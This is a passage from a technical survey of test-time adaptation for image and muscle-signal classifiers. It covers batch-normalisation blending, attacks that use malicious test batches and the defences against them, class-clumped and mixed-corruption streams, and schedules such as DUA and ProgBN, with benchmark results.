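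Park and colleagues tested such a *cumulative* attack by putting malicious images in every batch. On CIFAR-10-C, the untargeted version raised the running average's error from 21.65% with a single attacked batch to 24.06%. TENT's error rose from 28.13% to 31.35%, because tuning also carries damage forward. The error with Wu and colleagues' defence was 27.96% in both cases. (The CIFAR-10-C averages printed for this attack do not match the results for the individual corruptions, so the cumulative figures here are averages of those results.)

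The median largely stopped the build-up in TENT, where the error rose only from 20.30% to 20.83%, but not in the running average, where it rose from 17.77% to 20.64%.

Targeted attacks did not build up in the same way. Their success rate against the running average on CIFAR-10-C was 18.18% with a single attacked batch and 16.13% with continuous attacks. Each batch had a new victim and a new wrong label, so the shifts probably pointed in different directions and partly cancelled out.

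### Attackers who cannot see other users' images

The attacker in these experiments has almost complete knowledge of the system. Park and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, who prepares the images using only the network's initial parameters while the service keeps tuning its own copy. With this attacker, the targeted success rate against TENT on CIFAR-10-C fell from 72% to 54% without the median and from 18% to 11% with it.

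Su restricts the attacker further. The attacker knows the network's design and initial parameters but cannot see its current parameters or anyone else's images, and cannot submit all the malicious images before adaptation begins. The attacker can infer how the network has changed only from the class probabilities that the service returns for the attacker's own images, and uses them to keep a private copy of the network up to date. In the main experiments, half of all the images were malicious, and malicious batches came between those of other users.

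The next table shows the percentage error on honest users' images from CIFAR-10-C at severity 5. The last column gives the worse result of two new attacks that Su designed for these conditions. CoTTA and ROID adapt the network more cautiously, CoTTA by averaging its parameters over time and ROID by repeatedly mixing them with the original ones.

| Adaptation method | No attack | Wu and colleagues' attack, restricted | New attacks |
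|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.72 | 26.04 | 73.86 |
| EATA | 18.03 | 18.94 | 45.20 |
| SAR | 18.94 | 19.46 | 26.80 |
| CoTTA | 16.46 | 17.72 | 18.12 |
| ROID | 16.37 | 17.77 | 19.06 |

Wu and colleagues' attack lost most of its effect under these restrictions, which supports the view that earlier work overstated the risk. But the new attacks show that simple methods are still at serious risk. Under these attacks, TENT's error was far above the unadapted network's 43.81%. Even when only 10% of the images were malicious, it nearly doubled, from 20.72% to 39.20%.

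Su did not test MedBN or blended statistics. The defences in that study limit what the network learns, for example by ignoring uncertain images or averaging parameters over time. Combined with altered copies of each image, they reduced the error of a TENT-like method under the stronger attack from 73.86% to 19.76%.

Better batch statistics would probably help less here, because honest and malicious images were in separate batches. Malicious batches can only affect honest ones through something the network keeps between batches, such as its tuned parameters or a running average. Full replacement or a constant blend, with no tuning, keeps nothing between batches and should be unaffected.

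### Attacks on marked images

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, study a more selective threat, in which the attacker wants the network to give a chosen label only to images that carry a particular mark, such as a small patch or a faint pattern. Other predictions should look normal, so that a service's operators don't notice the attack if they have no correct labels to check against. The mark is already in the victims' images when the service receives them, for instance because it is on an object the victims photographed.

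This attacker also knows only the initial network and cannot see other users' images or the adaptation method. The attacker can change each pixel of their own images by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. The other assumptions favour the attacker more, since malicious images share a batch with the victims' images and make up half of it.

Attack success rates ranged from 79% to 96% on CIFAR-10-C, 67% to 93% on CIFAR-100-C and 88% to 97% on ImageNet-C, where the corruption was of medium severity. These ranges cover five methods that tune γ and β, and two kinds of mark. The success rate fell when the attacker controlled fewer images. It averaged about 60% when each batch's share of malicious images varied evenly between 10% and 50%, and about 38% when most batches were near the lower end.

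Nguyen and Nguyen tested their attack against MedBN on CIFAR-10-C, where it succeeded in 72% to 84% of trials. The median lowered the attack's success rate by only 5 to 16 percentage points, far less than in Park and colleagues' experiments.

They attribute MedBN's earlier success mainly to *gradient masking*, where a defence hides the information an attacker needs to improve the malicious images but doesn't remove the weakness. A small change to an activation usually doesn't move the median, so an attacker who works through the median learns little about how to improve the images. Their own attacker avoids this problem by preparing the images on the original network with ordinary batch normalisation.

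This is a serious objection to the evidence for MedBN, because Park and colleagues' main attack did work through the median. They also tested an attack designed to keep the median of the malicious images close to that of the honest ones. It succeeded in only 7% of trials against TENT with MedBN, but the success rate against TENT without MedBN also fell, from 72% to 32%, so this attack is a weak test of the defence.

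However, masking may not be the main reason for the new result. The theorem applies to the median only while malicious values are a minority, and here they made up half of the batch. Nguyen and Nguyen do not report testing MedBN with a smaller malicious share. Mixing images prepared on the original network into batches at 10% or 20% would show which explanation is right.

They did not test blended statistics either, but they tested CoTTA. Its parameter averaging reduced the attack's success rate to about 13%, but a modified attack raised it to about 41%.

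### Combining the median with a blend

The two defences complement each other because the median protects the centre of the distribution and a blend limits the inflation of the spread. They can easily be combined by averaging the training mean with η and the training variance with ρ². In the earlier example with L = 10, a combination at w = 0.6 turns the honest activations 0 and 1 into −0.03 and 0.43. The offset is about as small as with MedBN, and the gap of 0.45 is nearly as large as with the blend.

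Park and colleagues tested such combinations by adding the median to Wu and colleagues' defence and to the running average. The table shows the results, in percent, for attacks on a single batch.

| Test | MedBN alone | Median with blend and training statistics in last layers | Median with running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted success, CIFAR-10-C | 19.16 | 8.76 | 8.67 |
| Targeted success, CIFAR-100-C | 2.80 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
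| Targeted success, ImageNet-C | 0.36 | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| Error under untargeted attack, CIFAR-10-C | 22.34 | 19.06 | 17.77 |
| Error under untargeted attack, CIFAR-100-C | 48.55 | 47.84 | 43.35 |
| Error under untargeted attack, ImageNet-C | 69.74 | 69.24 | 70.22 |
| Error without attack, CIFAR-10-C | 15.19 | 15.20 | 15.14 |
| Error without attack, CIFAR-100-C | 40.77 | 41.79 | 40.47 |
| Error without attack, ImageNet-C | 69.55 | 68.27 | 70.18 |

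Adding the blend helps most on CIFAR-10-C, where it more than halves the success of targeted attacks without reducing accuracy. On ImageNet-C, it recovers 1.3 of the 2.9 points lost by using the median. It is hard to justify on CIFAR-100-C, where it raises error by a point when there is no attack and lowers it by only 0.7 points when there is. The running average gives better results on both CIFAR sets, but its protection weakens as the attack continues.

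These experiments used only one setting of the blend, always with training statistics in the last layers, so they do not show how much the blend itself contributes or which w suits a median. The combination might be more robust than MedBN alone when half of a batch is malicious, because the training statistics keep the same weight however many images the attacker controls. This is a guess, since Nguyen and Nguyen tested only the median.

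## Batches with too few classes or several kinds of corruption

A batch can give misleading statistics even when it is large and contains no malicious images. If a camera follows one dog for a minute, its batches are full of dog images, and the batch mean and variance then depend on the dog as well as the light or the weather. Critics say that blending addresses the wrong problem in such cases, because it reduces the influence of a misleading estimate without correcting it.

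### What a one-class batch does to the signal

Suppose a channel helps to separate cats from dogs. In training, cats have a mean activation of 0 and dogs 4, each with a variance of 1. The two classes are equally common, so the training mean is 2 and the variance is 1 + 4 = 5. After normalisation, later layers treat a negative value as a cat and a positive one as a dog. At test time, a change of lighting adds 1 to every activation, so cats average 1 and dogs 5.

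If the test batch is half cats and half dogs, full replacement subtracts 3 and removes the shift exactly. If it contains only dogs, full replacement subtracts 5, so the average dog lands on 0 and half of the dogs look like cats. A batch of only cats is also centred on 0 with the same spread, so the channel no longer separates the classes.

When a layer normalises a one-class batch with blended statistics, it fully preserves the differences between images of that class. By the same algebra as for AdaMixBN, it keeps only a share w of the distance between the batch mean and the training mean, which contains both the class signal and the shift. At w = 0.5, the average dog is 1.5 above the boundary, compared with 3 under standard inference, and the average cat is 0.5 below it, compared with 1.

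The table gives the resulting error rates in percent, assuming normal distributions and as many batches of cats as of dogs.

| Training weight w | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes in every batch | 8.0 | 5.9 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| One class per batch | 8.0 | 11.0 | 18.8 | 50.0 |

Lowering w helps in the first row and hurts in the second. A larger batch doesn't solve the problem, because a thousand dog images only give a more precise estimate of the same mean as ten. The pseudo-sample rule makes the problem worse, because it lowers w as the batch grows.

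A single image is safer than a batch of one class. If we treat an image as one number per channel, which is a simplification, the image is its own batch mean, so subtracting the blended mean from its activation x leaves w(x − μ_train). Every activation moves towards the boundary by the same factor, and none crosses it. Tomar, Vray and colleagues (2024), in *Un-Mixing Test-Time Normalization Statistics*, found a matching pattern on CIFAR-100-C when images of the same class tended to arrive together. A constant blend had its lowest error with one image per batch. The error rose with batch size at first, then fell again as larger batches included more classes.

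### Averaging over earlier batches

Even a random batch is missing classes if it is small enough, since two CIFAR-10 images can show at most two of the ten classes. Su and colleagues argue that the statistics of small batches are inaccurate more because the batches lack class variety than because they contain few images. In their view, methods that add training statistics "merely cover up" the bad estimate.

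They argue partly from a formula for the expected number of classes in a random batch, which, with ten classes, gives 1.82 for two images and 9.34 for 128. The formula is wrong for independent draws because it treats every split of the batch among the classes as equally likely. The usual formula for K classes and n images, K(1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ), gives 1.90 and almost exactly 10. By this formula, a random batch of 64 almost always contains all ten classes.

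When images arrive in random order, missing classes are one source of the sampling noise that blending was designed to reduce. They become a separate problem when the order is not random, but Su and colleagues assume random order and list this assumption as a limitation.

Their remedy has two steps. The first replaces the test-batch statistics with a running average over recent batches. A longer average covers more classes but includes more outdated images, so a rule sets its length by balancing the two. For CIFAR-10, the rule uses only the current batch at batch sizes of 64 or more, about 21 batches at sizes 4 and 16, and about 229 at sizes 1 and 2. The second step blends this average with the training statistics, using a weight w between 0 and 0.5 for each layer, so the training statistics still replace part of the test-time estimate.

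The table shows percentage error rates at severity 5 on streams that move from one corruption to the next. The averages cover batch sizes from 1 to 200 on the CIFAR sets and from 1 to 64 on ImageNet-C.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, 1 image | CIFAR-10-C, average | CIFAR-100-C, average | ImageNet-C, 1 image | ImageNet-C, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard inference | 43.50 | 43.50 | 46.45 | 82.00 | 82.00 |
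| Full replacement | 89.83 | 37.38 | 56.06 | 99.22 | 82.89 |
| Constant blend (α-BN) | 34.47 | 31.91 | 37.80 | 68.90 | 65.53 |
| Pseudo-sample size | 37.52 | 26.59 | 37.55 | 68.12 | 66.00 |
| Running average only | 24.95 | 21.61 | 39.80 | 84.74 | 72.47 |
| Running average and blend | 21.05 | 20.82 | 36.28 | 68.79 | 65.74 |

The CIFAR-10-C results support the criticism of blending. The running average alone beats both simple blends by a wide margin, and adding training statistics to it helps only a little. On ImageNet-C, the running average alone does worse than no adaptation when images arrive one at a time. Adding training statistics lowers the error by 16 points, to about the level of a constant blend that keeps no statistics from earlier images.

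### Several sets of statistics: UnMix-TNS

Tomar and colleagues tackle streams in which the classes really do arrive in clumps. Their method, UnMix-TNS, gives each layer K sets of means and variances, called components, where K is usually 16. The components start as randomly displaced copies of the training statistics, with smaller variances, so that together they reproduce the training mean and variance on average. For each image, the layer then does the following:

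1. It computes the image's own mean and variance in every channel.
2. It compares the image's means with those of each component and turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1. Usually, the most similar component gets most of the share.
3. It mixes the image's statistics into each component according to these shares, then pools all K components with equal weight, cross terms included. The result normalises the image.
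4. After each batch, it moves the stored components a little towards the images they resemble. Components that resemble none of the images barely change.

Equal weights are important because they keep the average from following the class mix of the current batch. If one component has settled on cats at 1 and another on dogs at 5, their average is 3 even when the batch contains only dogs, so the layer normalises the dogs as it would in a balanced batch. The method needs no labels, and a component won't necessarily match a class. But the method needs to have processed a variety of images since the shift. If only dogs have arrived since the lighting changed, the cat component still has its old value of 0 and the average is 2.5.

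UnMix-TNS is also related to blending. The shares add up to 1, so an image's own mean always has a weight of 1/K in the result. With K = 16 components, the first image therefore gets roughly a single-image blend with w = 0.94. UnMix-TNS becomes less like blending as its components move towards the test data.

The table gives error rates (%) on streams where images of the same class are clumped together and only one kind of shift occurs at a time. Batches held 64 images, or 16 for ImageNet-C. DomainNet-126 is a cleaned subset of DomainNet.

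| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C | DomainNet-126 | Clean CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard inference | 43.5 | 46.5 | 82.0 | 45.4 | 5.2 |
| Full replacement | 76.0 | 81.6 | 83.2 | 87.5 | 70.8 |
| Constant blend (α-BN) | 44.4 | 50.7 | 75.7 | 57.0 | 15.0 |
| One running average | 54.3 | 44.6 | 71.3 | 62.2 | 40.7 |
| UnMix-TNS | 27.0 | 39.2 | 70.6 | 45.5 | 8.6 |

UnMix-TNS has the lowest error of the adaptation methods in every column, but it only matches standard inference on DomainNet-126, and its error is 3.4 points higher on clean images. The constant blend avoids most of the harm of full replacement, but it helps only on ImageNet-C and nearly triples the error on clean CIFAR-10. TTN, which uses learned weights, also did much worse than standard inference on class-sorted images.

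Video is a more natural test because neighbouring frames usually show the same object. Tomar and colleagues added noise, rain and snow to the videos in ImageNet-VID. The average error was 70.4% with standard inference, 92.0% with full replacement, 74.4% with the constant blend and 68.6% with UnMix-TNS. UnMix-TNS's advantage over standard inference came from noise and rain. With snow, standard inference had the lowest error at 49.2%, followed by UnMix-TNS at 51.8% and the blend at 61.9%.

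Someone has to choose the number of components. Tomar and colleagues used 16 for most streams, 128 for mixed corruptions and 256 for video, and left open which number is best. They also found that UnMix-TNS helps mainly in the early and middle layers, while deep layers do better with the training statistics, as in Vianna and colleagues' experiment.

### Batches that mix corruptions

Mixed corruptions cause a different problem, because their shifts can cancel out in the batch mean. In the cats and dogs example, if half the images in a balanced batch come from a camera that adds 1 to every activation and half from one that subtracts 1, the batch mean is 2, the same as the training mean. Full replacement then leaves both shifts in place, and so does a blend at any w. This is an extreme case, but it shows why full replacement barely helped on shuffled ImageNet-C.

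The effect is weaker on CIFAR-10-C. In Su and colleagues' tests with batches of 200, full replacement had an error of 20.35% with one corruption at a time and 33.77% with mixed corruptions. The mixed-corruption error was still about ten points lower than with no adaptation. The constant blend's error fell as mixed batches got smaller, from 39.85% with 200 images to 34.47% with one. A single image has only one kind of corruption, so its statistics are noisy but reflect the right shift.

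Li Combeau, Michel and Yamasaki (2026), in *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview*, measured the effect of mixing on accuracy more directly. Their networks learned a series of labelled domains one by one, adapted to unlabelled images from the next domain, and then classified images from all of them. When normalised with the statistics of each evaluation batch, the same adapted networks scored 60.9% on single-domain batches and 53.9% on mixed batches. Networks that had 200 stored old images to train on scored 60.7% and 58.0%. These scores are averages over six benchmarks, which include changes of style and content as well as corruptions.

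Mixing corruptions in a batch lowers accuracy much more for some corruptions than for others. On CIFAR-100-C, networks without stored images classified 72.7% of low-contrast pictures correctly using statistics from low-contrast pictures alone, but only 49.2% using statistics from mixed batches. For brightness changes, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 71.4%. Accuracy probably falls most for low contrast because low contrast shrinks the variation in a channel, so the variance of a mixed batch is far too large for those pictures.

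UnMix-TNS does not solve this problem. When Li Combeau and colleagues added it to the adaptation method ROID, ROID scored 47.1% without stored images and 49.2% with them, compared with 54.4% and 58.0% using the ordinary statistics of the mixed batches. In Tomar and colleagues' own results with clumped classes and mixed corruptions, UnMix-TNS had errors of 50.1% on CIFAR-100-C and 84.3% on ImageNet-C, slightly worse than no adaptation. The constant blend had even higher errors, 64.4% and 86.7%.

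Keeping separate statistics for each domain worked better. Li Combeau and colleagues' method, DOSE, estimates which domain an image comes from by comparing its early features with stored summaries. It then weights the outputs of two normalisations, one for the new domain and one for the old ones. With ROID, DOSE scored 55.8% without stored images and 61.6% with them, using no statistics from the evaluation batch. Choosing the most likely domain scored within 0.1 points of weighting, so the benefit comes from finding the right statistics rather than from averaging. But DOSE needs each new domain to arrive on its own first, and it helps little when domains differ in content rather than appearance.

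### Deciding when to adapt

If re-measured statistics help some batches and harm others, one could try to use them only where they help, perhaps judging by the size of the shift. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's tests on CIFAR-10-C, the accuracy gain from fully replacing the training statistics grew from 3.5 points at severity 1 to 23.1 at severity 5. For impulse noise at severity 5, replacement raised accuracy from 27.08% to 63.73%, but for the mildest brightness change it lowered accuracy by 0.79 points.

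Losses of that size are much smaller than those from batches with too few classes, where fully replacing the training statistics raised the error on clean CIFAR-10 by more than 65 points. A check for mild shifts would therefore miss the larger problem. It could even make it worse, because a batch of dogs differs from the training statistics and may look like a strong shift.

*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents PORTAL, a controller that uses labels to choose between several ways of predicting each batch. The options include the unchanged network, re-measured normalisation statistics, averaging the predictions for an image and its mirror image, and both changes together. The predictions are fixed before anyone supplies a label, so one label tests every option. PORTAL requests labels where the options disagree and stops when the remaining labels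 could not change its choice. It then uses the best option for the rest of the batch.

On PACS, a network trained only on photographs and tested on images grouped by class reached 22.58% accuracy with re-measured statistics and mirroring, 50.88% when left unchanged, and 51.28% with PORTAL. Nearly all of PORTAL's benefit therefore came from not adapting. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where adapting almost always helps, PORTAL reached 79.26%, slightly below the 79.65% from always using both changes. It needed about 612 labels over the 15 corruptions.

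Old labels can mislead the controller. In a simulated stream, Zhang and colleagues reversed the relationship between PORTAL's options and the correct labels partway through. A version that gave all its earlier labels full weight requested no new ones, and its accuracy fell from 72.21% to 22.54%. Giving old labels less weight brought accuracy back to 67.66%.

### What a simple blend still offers

A constant blend needs only the stored values and the current batch. The running average and UnMix-TNS must also carry statistics from batch to batch, DOSE needs separate domains, and PORTAL needs someone to label images.

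Blending also limits the damage, by an amount that depends on w. In the example with cats and dogs, full replacement lowers the overall error only if fewer than about 12% of batches contain a single class. Blending raises that limit to 29% at w = 0.5 and 41% at w = 0.8. Real networks can do much worse than the example, as the blend's 57.0% error on DomainNet-126 shows.

The best answer to this objection is to blend the training statistics with those of one image at a time. Neither the order of the classes nor the mixture of corruptions can then change a prediction. Su and colleagues report single-image errors for the constant blend of 34.5% on CIFAR-10-C, 41.2% on CIFAR-100-C and 68.9% on ImageNet-C. These errors should also hold for clumped and mixed streams.

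Tomar and colleagues used the same network designs, with matching errors before adaptation, so the results can be roughly compared. With clumped classes and one corruption at a time, UnMix-TNS is 7.5 points better than the single-image blend on CIFAR-10-C and 2 points better on CIFAR-100-C, but 1.7 points worse on ImageNet-C. With clumped classes and mixed corruptions, the single-image blend is better on all three, by 7 to 15 points. Larger batches remain more accurate when images arrive in random order with one kind of corruption.

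## Weights that change as test data accumulate: muscle signals and thin structures

A network in continuous use accumulates unlabelled data from its new surroundings, so the best training weight w may fall over time. Two papers from 2026 lower w on a schedule. The one on muscle signals does so because the test statistics become more accurate as a recording goes on. The one on images of blood vessels and roads, where the test statistics don't become more accurate, does so because tuning has changed the network's scales γ and shifts β.

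### DUA: a running average with a shrinking step

An earlier form of the idea is DUA (dynamic unsupervised adaptation), which Mirza, Micorek and colleagues (2021) introduced in *The Norm Must Go On*. DUA starts from the training statistics. For each new image, it makes 64 randomly flipped, cropped and rotated copies, measures their mean and variance, and moves the stored values a small step towards them. For the k-th image, the mean becomes

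μ_k = (1 − s_k)·μ_(k−1) + s_k·μ_image, where s_k = 0.1·0.94^k + 0.005

The variance follows the same rule. The step starts near 0.1, so the network adapts quickly. It then shrinks towards 0.005, so later images change the statistics less. With a constant step of 0.1, the statistics never settled.

Multiplying the factors (1 − s_k) gives the weight left on the training statistics, which is 0.63 after 5 images, 0.25 after 25 and 0.13 after 80. Without the minimum step of 0.005, the weight would level off at about 0.20. On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, the error fell from 49.2% to 36.4% after 5 images, 28.3% after 25 and 27.2% after 100.

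In the main comparison by Mirza and colleagues, DUA adapted on 80 images and had an error of 26.8%, against 32.9% for full replacement using the whole test set. DUA's error was also lower on CIFAR-100-C (57.3% against 59.6%), but higher on ImageNet-C (78.2% against 77.3%).

They conclude that the order of the images doesn't matter, because results hardly varied over 300 random shuffles. But a random shuffle almost never produces a long run of one class, so this test provides little evidence about video or other sorted streams.

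### Recognising gestures from muscle signals

Using electrodes on the forearm to measure the electrical activity of muscles, a network can recognise a grasp, for example to control a prosthetic hand. The electrodes sit slightly differently each time the user puts them on, and skin condition and fatigue also change, so each recording session is a new domain.

*Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for EMG-Based Gesture Recognition* (Touko, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of ten healthy people performing seven grasps. Each person repeated every grasp 12 times per session, with two sessions a day for five days. The first five sessions supplied the training data and the last five the test data. The network has about 47,000 parameters and applies convolutions over time, using only past and present signals. With rest periods excluded, it reached 85.1% accuracy on unseen data from the training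 sessions but only 56.6% on the later ones.

To adapt the network, Touko and colleagues average all activations since the start of the new session, counting every moment equally. They then blend this average with the training statistics, which stay unchanged. (Their α is the test share, so w = 1 − α.)

They first tried a range of constant weights after 2, 4, 7 or 14 repetitions of a grasp (about 8 to 112 seconds of signal). With 2 or 4 repetitions, a high w was safer because giving the test statistics a large share could reduce accuracy. With 7 or 14, a low w worked better and accuracy rose to about 69%.

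Another reason, besides sampling noise, is that the early statistics describe particular grasps as well as the new session. Two repetitions can include at most two of the seven grasps, whereas 14 include about six on average if each repetition is a random grasp.

These results led to a weight that falls with time:

w(t) = max(0, 1 − r·t/T)

Here t is the number of samples so far, T is the expected number in the session, and r sets how fast the weights change. With r = 1, the weight on the training statistics reaches zero at the end of the session, and with r = 2 it reaches zero halfway through. Under the pseudo-sample rule, it would never reach zero.

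The evidence for the schedule itself is limited. Touko and colleagues plot the error for two participants at several schedule speeds. Fast schedules made the error swing early on, slow ones reduced it more smoothly, and no speed was best throughout. The plots don't include a constant weight for comparison.

A more detailed description of the signals removes much of the delay. Touko and colleagues also fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the network's training features, then adjusted a small set of added weights until features from the new session had a similar distribution. After only a tenth of a repetition, this raised accuracy by about 13 points, while new normalisation statistics gave almost no improvement. After 21 repetitions the gains were nearly equal, at 13 points for the alignment and 12 for the new statistics. However, the alignment takes about 100 gradient steps, whereas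 updating a mean and a variance takes almost no computation.

New statistics can also fail completely in a different network. Odeyemi and Zhang (2026), in *Recognition and Label-Free Adaptation Across Recording Sessions in Surface-EMG Gesture Decoding*, used the same collection of recordings with a network that processes each electrode separately before combining them. Its early normalisation layers mix values from different electrodes in one batch, and re-estimating the statistics of these layers made the network predict the same gesture for every input. Matching only the mean and variance of the final features to their training values helped all ten participants, raising the average F1 score (which runs from 0 to 1) from 0.688 to 0.717. They did not test a blend of training and test statistics.

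### Forgetting earlier sessions

Touko and colleagues also tested each adapted network on sessions other than the one it had adapted to, and its error on them rose as w fell. After a tenth of a repetition, accuracy was 9 points lower on other sessions and had barely improved on the current one.

This loss is easy to reverse because blending leaves the network's weights unchanged, so restoring the training statistics restores the original network. Touko and colleagues point out that a device could do this whenever a new session begins. The loss matters when nobody knows that the session has changed. *Unsupervised Domain Adversarial Self-Calibration for Electromyographic-based Gesture Recognition* (2019) describes the hypothesis behind such methods, that the weights hold the differences between gestures and the normalisation statistics hold the differences between sessions. The early repetitions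 show that this separation is incomplete, since the statistics also depend on the gestures.

Li Combeau and colleagues measured the same kind of forgetting in their image networks. When the networks used the statistics of the next, unlabelled domain for every image, accuracy on the domain they had just learned fell by 27.5 points. It fell by only 0.6 points when each batch came from one domain and was normalised with its own statistics. The two figures cover different sets of adaptation methods, but the gap is large enough to show that most of the forgetting came from the statistics.

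Keeping some training examples can prevent the loss. When Touko and colleagues added a small store of them to their mixture-based alignment, accuracy on other sessions rose by 1 to 3 points. Accuracy on the current session rose by 9 to 12 points, slightly less than without the stored examples.

### ProgBN: a weight that follows the tuning

ProgBN is the normalisation part of the method in *Skeleton-Guided Progressive Test-Time Adaptation for Thin Curvilinear Structures*, which traces retinal blood vessels and roads. A small error can break a vessel or road in two, and the test images may come from a different kind of scanner. They arrive one at a time, and for the n-th image the training weight is

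w(n) = τ/(√n + τ)

The weight w reaches 0.5 at n = τ². The retinal experiments use τ = 1, so w is 0.5 for the first image, 0.25 for the ninth and 0.09 for the hundredth. The road experiments use τ = 5, which gives 0.83 for the first image, 0.5 for the 25th and 0.33 for the hundredth.

The formula resembles the pseudo-sample rule, with τ as the prior and √n as the evidence, but ProgBN measures each image's mean and variance, uses them once and discards them. Because it never pools statistics across images, the hundredth estimate is no more precise than the first. Only the tuning of γ and β accumulates, by one gradient step per image. At first, γ and β suit signals normalised with training statistics. Once they have adapted to the test images, a large weight on the training statistics limits the network's performance.

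The square root comes from a rough argument about these steps. Over n steps, the useful part of the changes grows in proportion to n and the random part in proportion to √n, so their ratio, which measures how far the tuning has progressed, grows as √n. The argument assumes that the useful part of each step stays the same size, although it should shrink as γ and β approach their best values.

The main evidence is a comparison of schedules along the test stream, averaged over all the datasets. Among the constant weights, a blend dominated by training statistics did best at first. Full replacement with test statistics started lowest but later overtook that blend. The square-root schedule improved results the most at every point, ahead of the linear and logarithmic schedules. Every estimate comes from one image, so more precise statistics can't explain why full replacement overtook the blend.

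*SPeaR* fits this explanation too. Its experiments changed the batch size but kept the number of parameter updates fixed, and the best weight stayed at 0.5. This is what we would expect if the best weight depends on the amount of tuning.

A second ProgBN experiment is harder to reconcile with the explanation. It compares ways of setting the statistics without tuning. The table shows Dice scores, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

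| Statistics | Retina, same kind of scan | Retina, different kind of scan | Roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training statistics | 53.51 | 37.72 | 61.40 |
| Full replacement | 63.04 | 41.01 | 50.15 |
| Pseudo-sample size | 56.99 | 44.73 | 63.56 |
| Constant blend (α-BN) | 61.40 | 43.19 | 61.32 |
| Learned weights (TTN) | 61.17 | 46.62 | 61.29 |
| ProgBN | 64.12 | 47.07 | 62.80 |

ProgBN has the highest score in both retinal columns, but γ and β never change here, so its changing weight can't be tracking their adaptation. It may have scored higher because its average weight was better. With τ = 1, w averages 0.26 over a stream of 20 images, and the table includes no constant weight near that value. The paper also uses a larger τ for roads because road images vary more, which has no obvious connection with how fast γ and β adapt.

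ProgBN's statistics alone nevertheless supplied 10.6 of the 14.1 Dice points that the full method gained on retinal images. The tuning combines predictions from six rotated or mirrored versions of an image, extracts the centre lines of the vessels or roads, and trains the network to fill them in. Together with a second objective that rewards confident predictions, this raised the Dice scores to 67.58, 51.49 and 63.03.

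### When the shift changes again

These schedules all assume a single, lasting shift. DUA takes its largest steps at the start, so its first images need to be representative. The muscle-signal schedule requires knowing when a session begins and roughly how long it will last. ProgBN counts every image as progress towards the same tuning goal.

Test streams often break these assumptions. Maharana and colleagues describe a standard benchmark that switches abruptly to a new corruption after 10,000 CIFAR images or 5,000 ImageNet images, and others in which conditions change gradually or return later. Suppose that a stream has 1,000 observations with one shift, followed by 100 with another. If nothing resets, the statistics have the following make-up, in percent:

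| Method | Old shift | New shift | Training statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUA | 60 | 39 | less than 1 |
| Average since the start, training statistics phased out | 91 | 9 | 0 |
| ProgBN, τ = 1 | 0 | 97 | 3 |
| ProgBN, τ = 5 | 0 | 87 | 13 |

The average since the start recovers most slowly, and it takes longer the later the change comes. With its minimum step, DUA replaces half of the old statistics in about 140 images. ProgBN's statistics switch at once, but its γ and β still suit the old shift, and w is too low for the training statistics to offer much stability, so by the reasoning behind ProgBN, w should rise again.

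Niloy, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) measured the damage for DUA in *Effective Restoration of Source Knowledge in Continual Test Time Adaptation*. They tested DUA on 15 corruptions in a row at severity 5, with and without restoring the original network each time the corruption changed. The table gives average error rates in percent.

| Test images | No adaptation | DUA, never reset | DUA, reset at each change | DUA, automatic resets |
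|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-C | 46.3 | 44.9 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| ImageNet-C | 82.1 | 83.6 | 71.2 | 71.8 |

Without resets, DUA lost most of its benefit on CIFAR-100-C and did worse than no adaptation on ImageNet-C. The harm depends on how much the next shift differs from the previous ones. On CIFAR-100-C, the first three corruptions are all types of noise, and keeping the old statistics slightly reduced the error on the third (42.2%, against 42.8% with a reset). On defocus blur, which came next, the error was 56.8% without a reset and 33.1% with one.

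Mirza and colleagues had found a milder effect when they switched an object detector between clear weather and fog. Its score on clear images dropped by 5.8% at one switch and soon recovered. The effects of malicious batches can persist in running statistics in the same way as those of an old shift.

The automatic resets use a second running average in an untouched copy of the network. The average's step size grows with the distance between the new batch's statistics and the average so far. The step shrinks while conditions stay the same and jumps when they change, and a large enough jump triggers a reset. This method might miss a slow change, and a sudden run of images from one class could trigger an unnecessary reset.

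A weight based on the measured shift can recover without a reset. Sójka and colleagues keep the original training statistics and smooth only the weight w over time, so w can rise again when conditions return to normal. DOSE, by Li Combeau and colleagues, chooses statistics for each image, so it needs no schedule and also works when old and new conditions alternate.
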